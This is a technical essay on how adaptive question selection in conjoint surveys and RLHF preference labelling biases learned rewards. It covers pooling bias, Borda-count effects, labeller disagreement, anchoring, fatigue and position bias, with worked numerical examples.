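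The researcher therefore gets direct answers about the handle only from buyers who care more about the logo, and those answers average 23.3 points instead of 30. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* shows that if values are spread evenly over δ points on either side of the mean, the answers to the second question are too low by δ/3 on average. Here δ is 20.

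In this example, the first question doesn't reduce the bias, although the appendix says it does because everyone answers it. The first answers show only that the two features are worth the same on average, and a pooled least-squares fit that puts both at 23.3 is consistent with that. Pooling causes the error by discarding the link between each buyer's answers. The first question does help a researcher who keeps those answers together. The buyer above preferred the handle by 20 points and valued the logo at 20, so the handle must be worth 40. Doing this for every buyer and averaging the results gives 30 for both features.

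Hauser and Toubia then simulated 1,000 buyers who each answered 20 questions from Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA). The buyers' partworths varied around the population means with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows the average partworth from a single least-squares fit to everyone's answers.

| Answers used in the pooled fit | Average partworth |
|---|---|
| True population average | 54.6 |
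| Original answers | 32.2 |
| Same questions and tastes, new response errors | 31.8 |
| Same questions and response errors, new tastes | 55.6 |
| Same questions, new tastes and new errors | 55.2 |

The original pooled estimate was 41 per cent too low. The estimate recovered only when the buyers had new tastes, because each buyer's questions were then unrelated to what that buyer valued. When Hauser and Toubia instead used the original answers to estimate each buyer's partworths separately, endogeneity bias made the average 6.3 points too high.

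The pooled error also changed the estimated dollar values. The partworth of a 30-dollar discount fell from 20.0 to 8.6 points, proportionally more than the partworth of the most valuable feature, which fell from 99.9 to 63.0. A manufacturer using the pooled estimates would conclude that this feature was worth 220 dollars to the average buyer, when it was worth 150.

The laptop-bag survey had a similar pattern. Pooled partworths were 53 per cent lower in the group that answered ACA's questions than in the group that answered fixed ones. Within the ACA group, pooling also lowered the handle's value from 55.5 points, the average of the individual estimates, to 16.4, whereas with fixed questions the value hardly changed. Both figures come from the same 80 people, so differences between the groups can't explain the fall.

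### Why shrinkage does not remove the bias

About a quarter of ACA studies used hierarchical Bayes at the time. This method doesn't solve the problem, because it estimates the population mean from the same unbalanced answers. Suppose a buyer's own answers correctly put the handle at 30 points, but the estimated mean is 23.3. If the two figures are equally precise, shrinkage averages them and changes the correct estimate to 26.7. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation, the population means from hierarchical Bayes were significantly too low.

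Hauser and Toubia attribute the bias to the data, not the estimator. That may be too pessimistic, because a hierarchical model that meets the conditions for ignorable selection should recover the mean. This simulation resembled the main one, in which the fit left out ACA's initial ratings. If this fit left them out too, the omission could account for some of the bias.

This form of the bias arises only when people's preferences determine which questions they get. Most adaptive methods for reward models instead choose queries using a single model of all labellers. If the developer then assigns those queries at random, people with different tastes answer the same mix. But the bias could arise even without an adaptive rule, when chatbot users compare answers to requests they wrote themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a developer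 combines their answers can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

### How selection can change the winner

Random assignment doesn't solve the whole problem, because the choice of pairs matters even when all labellers compare the same pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and all of them always choose according to their ranking. The table compares their preferences with the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited labels.

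| Comparison | Share of labellers | Prediction, all pairs sampled equally | Prediction, only A–B and A–C sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% | 50% |

With equal sampling, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 60 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The fitted model ranks them in that order, although most labellers prefer A to B. If the developer samples only the two closest pairs, the model ranks A first and scores B and C equally, even though every labeller prefers B to C.

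The B–C comparison is the only evidence that B is acceptable to both groups. A ranks first if this comparison makes up less than one-seventh of the labels and the rest are divided equally between the other pairs. Collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes the developer more certain of that result. Inverse propensity weights would restore B's lead if the rule sometimes selects the B–C pair.

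It isn't obvious which winner is right. Suppose a 60% majority values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B then has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. But if the majority values B at only 1, and the minority values A at 8, A has the higher average, 9.2 against 4.6. The labels are identical in both cases because neither group's ranking changes. A developer has to decide what the reward should represent, and an adaptive rule can determine this without anyone noticing.

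### Hidden context and Borda count

The result under equal sampling is an example of a general theorem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeller's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average probability of beating the others. This is equivalent to Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

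Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80 per cent of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model will learn to rate information about the grant as unhelpful, even though leaving it out harms the other students far more than including it bothers the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. A Bradley–Terry fit does recover it in some cases, for example when people differ only by independent noise with the same normal distribution for every option.

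The theorem assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often, and adaptive selection breaks this assumption. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give the condition that holds for any sampling scheme. With unlimited data, the fitted rewards r satisfy, for every option x,

Σ ν(x, y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ ν(x, y) p(x preferred to y)

where the sums run over all the other options y. Here ν(x, y) is the share of queries that compare x with y, σ is the logistic formula, and p is the share of people who prefer x. Each option's predicted wins therefore have to match its actual wins in the comparisons that the developer collected. In the example, sampling only A–B and A–C leaves out all of B's wins over C.

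Gölz and colleagues show how bad this can get with a chain of options for a population divided into three equal groups. Each new option is slightly better than the last for two groups and much worse for the third. For example, the first option might give everyone a utility of 0.333. The second gives two groups 0.488 and the third group nothing. It wins 51 per cent of comparisons with the first, but lowers average utility to 0.325. At each later step, the group with the most utility loses all of it. If nearly all the queries compare neighbouring options, the model gives the highest reward to the last option, whose average utility approaches zero. The construction is artificial, but a sampling scheme that favours close contests would select these neighbouring pairs. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

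Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60 per cent group claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons under equal sampling, and A would come first. The majority gets the same result without misreporting if labellers are never asked to compare B with C.

### Do uncertainty rules seek out disagreement?

Some selection rules keep asking about the same pair. Suppose the developer starts with 100 labels on each of the three pairs and then always asks about the pair whose prediction is closest to 50 per cent, as utility balance and uncertainty sampling do. That pair is A–B, at 42 per cent. New labels move its prediction up to 50 per cent and then towards 60, but A–B remains the pair closest to 50 per cent, so the rule never returns to B–C. Ignoring chance variation, A overtakes B after 100 more labels. *CoAct* describes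 a rule that would behave the same way.

D-optimality behaves better here because it also accounts for how much the developer has already learned about each pair. In this example it would keep using about a quarter of its labels on B–C, and B would stay first. Information gain ranks pairs almost the same way once the learner has many labels. Early on, however, it can treat disagreement among labellers as uncertainty that more labels would resolve. In pair 2 of the three-pair example, a single answer would normally favour one half of the sampled reward functions. If the labellers are evenly divided, new answers keep contradicting each other until every reward function predicts 0.5. Information gain then favours other pairs, but utility balance still gives this pair its best score.

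Uncertainty sampling tends to collect too few labels when opinions are less evenly divided. In the college example, a prediction of 80 per cent against the grant information looks fairly settled, so the method would tend to skip that question and collect more labels on questions that divide people equally. The low-income students would then have few chances to show that their answers consistently differ.

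Zhou and Biyik provide some indirect evidence from simulated robotics tasks. They compared selection rules and found that information gain worked best, followed by ensemble disagreement and then by prediction entropy, which is highest when the model rates both options about equally. With either of the last two rules, their own method and its strongest competitor learned no faster than with random queries. A single reward function supplied all the labels, some of them deliberately wrong, so choosing pairs the model rates about equally can be a poor strategy even when nobody disagrees. The experiment didn't measure how often each rule would choose pairs that real people disagree about.

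Near-even predictions are less of a concern when a question has a correct answer. A step in a calculation is usually either right or wrong, so a near-even prediction about it mostly means the model has more to learn. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies reward models that judge individual steps of reasoning. It selects training data using both near-even predictions and ensemble disagreement, and finds that the two measures complement each other.

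### Detecting and modelling disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In the A–B–C example, such a model could give A a wide range, because one group ranks it first and the other ranks it last.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The predicted ranges were wider when the researchers combined the two kinds of labels. In one version of the method, the answer's text accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in utility in the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone.

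The researchers also tested requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the distributional model did so 32 per cent of the time when it used average scores, but only 13 per cent when it scored each answer near the bottom of the range it predicted. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points below the ordinary model's. The drop in harmful choices came from the cautious scoring, which penalises answers that people disagree about. This helps prevent harm, but it would also penalise the grant information that only some students need.

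Modelling people separately requires more than anonymous pairwise labels. A 60–40 split between A and B could come from two groups with opposite preferences, or from identical people who each choose A 60 per cent of the time. If a developer asks each person about two equivalent pairs, members of the two groups will always give the same answer twice, while the identical people will do so only 52 per cent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify the different types of labeller, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that correlations between several comparisons by the same person can also provide useful information. A developer should therefore record who gave each label and get several labels from each person.

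Liu and colleagues describe personalised reward models in which the weights on an answer's features depend on what the developer knows about the labeller. For instance, the effect of a cautious tone on the reward might vary with the labeller's profession. Such models can share information between similar people, but two labellers with the same recorded characteristics get the same reward function, even if their tastes differ.

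Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, changes how the developer uses the comparisons. It looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this approach to a voting method called maximal lotteries. In the A–B–C example, Nash learning chooses A under either sampling scheme, as long as every pair gets enough labels, because A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's worst-case loss of average utility doesn't depend on how often the developer samples each pair. If people choose their favourite answer over their least favourite 99 per cent of the time, the method achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. This protects against skewed sampling, but the method sides with the majority and gives no weight to B's broad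 support.

### Choosing labellers as well as queries

Adaptive selection can also choose who answers. Liu and colleagues review methods that give each labeller a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. A labeller with a higher β chooses the better answer more consistently. For a difference in reward of d, one label provides information in proportion to

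β²p(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

When the reward difference d between two responses is 0.5, a labeller with a reliability β of 2 provides more than three times as much information as one with a β of 1. When d is 4, the less reliable labeller provides 13 times as much as the more reliable one, whose answer is almost certain in advance. The best labeller therefore depends on the query, and Liu and colleagues describe a method that uses D-optimality to choose the query and labeller together. The method also lets a labeller's reliability vary with the type of conversation, since someone may judge code well and medical advice badly.

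These methods generally assume that labellers share one reward function and differ only in how accurately they report it. If their values differ, the method can misclassify dissent as carelessness. Under equal sampling in the A–B–C example, labellers in each group agree with the model's ranking on two of the three pairs, so they look equally reliable. If the developer asks only about A–B and A–C, the majority agrees with the model on both pairs and the minority on neither. A rule that selects labellers who look reliable would then exclude the minority, and the developer would lose the evidence that could have corrected the ranking.

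It would be safer for developers to decide first whom the reward model should represent, and then set each group's share of the labels. The selection rule could still choose the most reliable people within each group. Fixed shares would prevent the rule from excluding a group, but they wouldn't correct an unbalanced choice of pairs.

### Personal reward models

Market researchers often avoid pooling by estimating a separate utility function for each person from a short adaptive interview. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) do something similar with a language model in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their system groups examples of an AI agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group. The person says whether the behaviour is acceptable and why. The language model, GPT-3.5, then suggests which features seem to matter to the person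 and which others they might consider. Finally, the system asks about the example for which the model's predicted probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are closest, a selection rule much like utility balance. The model's input includes the whole conversation when it judges new behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to train a new network for each person.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully. They used 12 features between them, and only two of them relied on the same set. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

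| Method | Examples per person | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model from the full conversation | 4 | 68% |
| Personal model without the suggested features | 4 | 59% |
| Personal neural network | 30 | 59% |
| One neural network for everyone | 30 | 48% |

The shared network had 21 times as much data as each personal network, but it did no better than guessing. People disagreed too much for one model to describe them.

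The second study asked nine people how a self-driving car should act when every option would harm someone. They agreed with one another more, and pooling their data was much less harmful. With 30 examples per person, simple networks were 79 per cent accurate when trained separately for each person and 77 per cent accurate when trained on everyone's examples. For networks that had to learn from images, pooling raised accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent. The conversational model reached only 65 per cent from six examples. Whether a developer should pool data therefore depends on how much people disagree and how much data each provides.

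These studies are better evidence for personal models than for adaptive questions. The version without suggested features chose its examples by the same procedure, so the improvement from 59 to 68 per cent came from the extra conversation. Blair and colleagues did not test randomly chosen examples, and they used small groups recruited from a single university.

The method needs few examples, but it doesn't necessarily save people's time. In the orchard study, the conversation took 16 minutes on average, while labelling 50 examples took less than 14. A developer could therefore have collected more than 50 ordinary labels from each person in the same time. The personal networks used only 30, and their accuracy might have improved with more.

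If one chatbot has to serve everyone, the developer also has to combine the personal models. In the A–B–C example, the developer would at least know that 60 per cent of people put A first and 40 per cent put it last. The developer could then choose openly whether to follow the majority, maximise an estimated average or protect the people who would be worst off.

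## When the choice of questions changes the answers

Adaptive selection can distort a learned reward even if every labeller answers each query exactly as they would in any other survey. But people don't always answer so steadily. A run of hard questions may tire them, and one question may suggest an answer to the next. The likelihood for adaptive data normally contains the factor P(answer | query, θ), where θ stands for the true utilities. If earlier questions affect the answer, the correct factor is

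P(answer | query, earlier queries and answers, θ)

The selection rule still drops out of the likelihood, but a developer who leaves the history out of P fits the wrong model. Danaf and colleagues excluded measurement errors from their analysis, so their argument for ignoring selection doesn't cover this case.

### Do close comparisons make people think harder?

Market researchers disagree about how a nearly equal pair affects the person judging it, and Hauser and Toubia describe both sides. Huber and Hansen wrote in 1986 that respondents are more interested in pairs that are hard to judge, and Orme suggested in 1999 that hard choices provide better information. But Green, Krieger and Agarwal thought in 1991 that respondents spread their answers over more of the rating scale than such small differences justify.

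A theory Shugan published in 1980 helps explain how close comparisons could either help or harm. It holds that the mental effort a choice takes is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in utility, so halving the difference quadruples the effort. We would expect this relationship if people decide by averaging noisy impressions. Suppose each impression of the difference between two options has an error with a standard deviation of 2, and the better option leads by 1. Someone who averages four impressions will choose correctly 84 per cent of the time. If the lead is only 0.5, they need 16 impressions for the same accuracy, and if they stop after four they will be right 69 per cent of the time. Close comparisons therefore produce good answers only from people willing to put in the extra effort.

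The evidence for extra effort comes from choice questions. Haaijer and colleagues (2000), in *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments*, used response times to scale the errors in a choice model. This improved the model's fit and its predictions of held-out choices, even without the response times for those choices. Hauser and Toubia cite this study for the idea that people answer balanced questions more slowly and more accurately. The improved fit shows that response time helps predict how noisy an answer is. It is weaker evidence that people answer balanced questions more accurately than easy ones, because the extra time may only partly make up for the difficulty.

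With metric answers, the laptop-bag data suggest the opposite, because response errors were larger for the balanced questions. Hauser and Toubia add that their method may have underestimated those errors.

Evidence of stretching is harder to interpret, because the winner's curse also makes answers larger than the software predicted. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same close question in two surveys, one made up of close questions and one with a wide range of differences. The average answer will be larger in the survey of close questions if people stretch the scale, and the same in both if the winner's curse is the only cause. For example, a person might reserve the top of a ten-point scale for the largest difference they have seen. They would report a true difference of 2 as 2 in a survey where differences go up to 10, but as 10 in a survey where none exceeds 2, which makes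 the feature behind it look five times as valuable.

Sawtooth Software had addressed this scaling problem by the fifth version of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, according to Hauser and Toubia. Labellers could stretch the scale if they also rate how much better the winner is, but not if they only pick a winner.

### Follow-up prices

Economists have studied a simple kind of adaptive question in valuation surveys, which estimate what people would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. Researchers ask whether a household would pay a certain amount, then ask about a higher price if the answer is yes or a lower one if it is no. Two answers show what the household would pay more precisely than one. Danaf and colleagues describe a similar approach in adaptive travel surveys, where researchers make the option a person has chosen less attractive to see whether they switch.

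This only works if the person has the same value in mind both times. Economists have often found that the second answers imply different values from the first, commonly lower ones. One proposed cause is anchoring, in which people who are unsure of their own value move it towards the first price they hear. Another is that the second price changes what people think of the offer. Someone who agreed to pay 50 dollars may see a request for 75 as an attempt to overcharge them. Someone who refused to pay 50 may suspect that a 25-dollar version would be worse, or that refusing again could get them an even lower price.

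Suppose people's true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. The first price is 50 dollars, and the follow-up is 75 or 25. The table shows the share of people who appear willing to pay each follow-up price under two assumptions. In the first, people move their value 30 per cent of the way towards 50 dollars after the first question. In the second, everyone lowers their value by 10 dollars.

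| Price | True share | With anchoring | With lower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dollars | 75% | 86% | 65% |
| 75 dollars | 25% | 14% | 15% |

Anchoring makes people look more alike than they are. It leaves the average unchanged here only because the first price equals the average value. Suspicion of the offer instead lowers the whole curve. Anchoring and suspicion give almost the same result at 75 dollars, so a researcher needs both follow-up prices to tell them apart. The true shares come from separate groups who hear 25 or 75 dollars as their first price.

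The same problem could arise whenever an adaptive method narrows down one quantity through a series of related questions. Under the polyhedral method, a buyer who has just chosen a 30-dollar discount over a handle may next see the same choice with a 15-dollar discount. She may reject the new offer because it looks worse than the old one. Chatbot labellers usually see a new request each time, which should weaken this effect. It would be a bigger concern if a rule kept sending one person slightly different versions of the same answer.

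### Queries that people can answer easily

Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that a robot should consider how easy a question is to answer as well as how much it could learn from the answer. Information gain accounts for both. In their simulations, it led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early queries, and slightly fewer than random selection.

They then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 queries from each rule for each task, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options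 apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those queries.

This is good evidence that the choice of rule affects how hard people find the questions. But the queries were mixed, so any fatigue from the hard ones also affected answers to the easy ones, and the experiment can't show whether a long run of close comparisons tires people. Participants also ranked the relevant features before they began, which was meant to make them more consistent. Chatbot labellers don't normally do this. The alternative rule was volume removal, which can favour identical options, so the benefit over a better rule might be smaller.

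Information gain also depends on the assumed model of human error. If people are less accurate on close pairs than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the rule will overestimate how much information those pairs provide. The penalty that Bıyık and colleagues subtract from each query's score can help. It can reflect the time a question takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. One version favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, since these may be easier to interpret.

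### An "about equal" option

In other simulations, Bıyık and colleagues let labellers answer "about equal". They modelled labellers as reporting a tie whenever the perceived lead of one option is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, labellers report a tie 46 per cent of the time when the options are equally good, and 4 per cent when one leads by 4.

A learner can get information from a tie that it can't get from a forced choice. Suppose half of the learner's sampled reward functions rate two options as equal, a quarter rate A higher by 4 and a quarter rate B higher by 4. If the labeller has to choose and picks A, the learner can rule out most of the functions that favour B, but the probability that the options are equal stays at exactly 50 per cent. If the labeller answers "about equal", that probability rises to 92 per cent.

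The option consistently reduced wrong answers in the simulations. It also improved learning, although Bıyık and colleagues note that this may have come partly from the information in the ties. The user study didn't offer the option, so it doesn't show how real people would use it. Some may choose it to avoid thinking, and the threshold may differ between people. The researchers extended their method to estimate each user's threshold.

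### Answers without a settled preference

Difficulty matters less if the labeller has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in human feedback. They draw on Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, and it can depend on the type of question. In some experiments, people chose A over B but rated B higher on a numerical scale, so choice answers and metric answers can conflict even when both are sincere.

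Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these pairs. They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the request, the answer and the model were identical. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 57 per cent of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only answers that were already inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

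In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Of 281 pairs of ratings for requests with the same meaning but different wording, 17 per cent differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The comparison covers only three pairs of requests, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere.

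The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the 13-point gap could be an artefact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything above 85 has no room for a 15-point difference. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

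Neither analysis involved adaptive selection, but both suggest where it might go wrong. As with evenly divided labellers, utility balance will keep selecting pairs that nobody has a preference between, while information gain should eventually drop them if the answers look random. But if the answers depend on wording or context, a learner that ignores context could mistake a pattern in the questions for people's tastes.

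One response is to help people form a view before asking for labels. Blair and colleagues designed their conversational system to do this, and its predictions were more accurate with the reflective conversation than without it. However, participants labelled the 50 test scenarios after the conversation. Since the language model had suggested features to consider, it may have helped create some of the preferences it later predicted. A fairer test would also collect labels from people before the conversation, or from a separate group who never had it.

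### Strain shared by many labellers

A labeller's state can also affect their answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) defines this state as the labeller's current mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. It suggests that long periods of stressful or distressing work may change which answers labellers reward, for example by making them favour immediate emotional validation. It proposes tests for this effect but doesn't measure it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is less about people who compare chatbot answers.

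If labellers have good and bad days independently of one another, and these balance out, they add noise that fades as labels accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction remains. Suppose a measured answer leads a more soothing one by 1 when labellers are rested, but trails it by 0.5 when they are under strain. If half the labels come from each state, the measured answer wins 55 per cent of the time, and its estimated lead settles at 0.22 however many labels the developer collects.

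Checking whether labellers agree won't reveal the problem if they all work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 100 labellers have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent labellers. Adaptive selection could help create such conditions by sending a long series of borderline harmful answers to the same team. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that developers often lack records of what labellers have seen, how long they have worked and when they took breaks, so checking for this afterwards may be impossible.

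### Why irrelevant cues decide near-ties

When two answers are close in quality, labellers are more easily swayed by unrelated cues, such as which answer comes first on the screen. Suppose a labeller favours the first answer by 0.4 units of reward. The table shows how often the labeller picks the better answer in each position.

| True lead | Better answer shown first | Better answer shown second |
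|---|---|---|
| 0 (two equal answers) | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% |

Position has the same weight in every row, but it changes the result far more often when the answers are close. In an exact tie, it switches one label in ten to the first answer. If 10 per cent of random queries are ties and position hardly matters elsewhere, it affects about 1 per cent of all labels. If an adaptive rule raises the share of ties to 80 per cent, position affects about 8 per cent.

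Showing the answers in random order removes most of this bias. With a true lead of 1, the average of the two positions is 72 per cent, which gives an estimated lead of 0.96. Random order doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, because an answer's length stays the same wherever it appears. If labellers give longer answers a fixed bonus, that bonus will also decide close comparisons more often than others. The developer can correct for this by including length in the model of how labellers choose and leaving it out of the reward, but only if the data contain enough pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

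A language model judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input can still let a cue such as position or length decide every near-tie. If being first adds 0.4 to an answer's score and the better answer is otherwise ahead by 0.3, the judge will always pick whichever answer comes first. This could look like reliability if the order never changes. To detect it, the developer has to swap the order of the answers, and can then treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. If both verdicts favour the longer answer, the developer still can't tell whether it won on quality or on length.

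### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers usually change the model to fit people's answers, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the model. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. Because the researchers had taught everyone these rewards first, they knew which reward function the answers should reveal.

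Two models of preference can disagree about such clips. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the clip that earns more points, while under the regret model they prefer the one with better decisions. Suppose one vehicle takes three steps away from the goal and picks up a coin, scoring −2, and the other takes three steps towards the goal, scoring −3. The first vehicle is ahead by 1 point on partial return. But it ends six steps further from the goal than the second, so it is behind by 5 points on regret.

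In the first experiment, the researchers showed about 40 people per condition either each clip's partial return or its regret. In both conditions, answers moved significantly towards the matching model. In the second experiment, they trained ten people per condition to calculate one of the two quantities, and answers again moved towards the matching model. Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models and settings.

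These experiments are unusually direct evidence that an interface can change people's answers while the reward function they are judging by stays the same. But when people learned a method in one game and then judged clips from another, training in partial return still had an effect, while training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people in the regret group reported more trouble focusing. The untrained group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

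The method is harder to justify for chatbots, where nobody knows the true reward. A developer who teaches labellers to judge by a formula will get more predictable answers, but those answers may leave out something the labellers care about. The researchers also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Labellers who notice that the questions depend on their earlier answers might have more reason to do this.

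### Why reweighting does not repair the answers

Inverse propensity weights correct the mix of queries but not errors in the answers. If a series of hard comparisons tires labellers so much that they answer 30 per cent of queries at random, an option with a true lead of 1 will win 66 per cent of the time instead of 73, and its estimated lead will be 0.67. Giving each of these answers ten times the weight still yields 66 per cent. A true lead of 4 becomes 1.64. Because the larger lead shrinks by a greater proportion, multiplying all the rewards by one factor won't restore the true leads.

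Asking new people the same questions removes endogeneity bias, but if they get the questions in the same tiring order, their answers will have the same distortion as the first set. The new labellers should get the questions in random order, mixed with easier ones.

A noise model can allow for difficulty or fatigue, for example by multiplying the difference in reward by a factor that falls as the session goes on. If this factor drops from 1 to 0.5 halfway through, an option with a lead of 2 wins 88 per cent of early comparisons and 73 per cent of late ones. A model that ignores the change will estimate the lead at 1.42, but one that includes it can recover the true value. Adaptive rules often select comparisons between options with closer rewards later in the session, so a drop in consistency could come from either fatigue or smaller leads. The developer needs some randomly chosen queries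 throughout the session to separate these two causes.

Response times can also help, but a slow answer may mean that the pair was close or that the labeller was careful or tired. People also tend to answer faster as a survey goes on, perhaps because they have had practice or lost interest. *Means matter, but variance matter too* (Rose and Black, 2006) linked response times to both the average and the spread of people's estimated tastes. A developer who ignores response times might therefore mistake differences in how people answer for differences in what they want.

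Repeating queries is a more direct check, if the repeats are far enough apart that labellers don't remember their first answer. Some inconsistency is normal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller with stable tastes will give the same answer twice 61 per cent of the time when the lead is 1, and 91 per cent of the time when it is 3. If labellers repeat themselves only 75 per cent of the time on pairs with an estimated lead of 3, either the estimate is too high or their answers are changing. Repeating some queries in new words and with the options swapped can help show why.

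These checks still miss people who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, though both could pass every repeat test. To detect this difference, the developer has to ask labellers what they thought the question meant.
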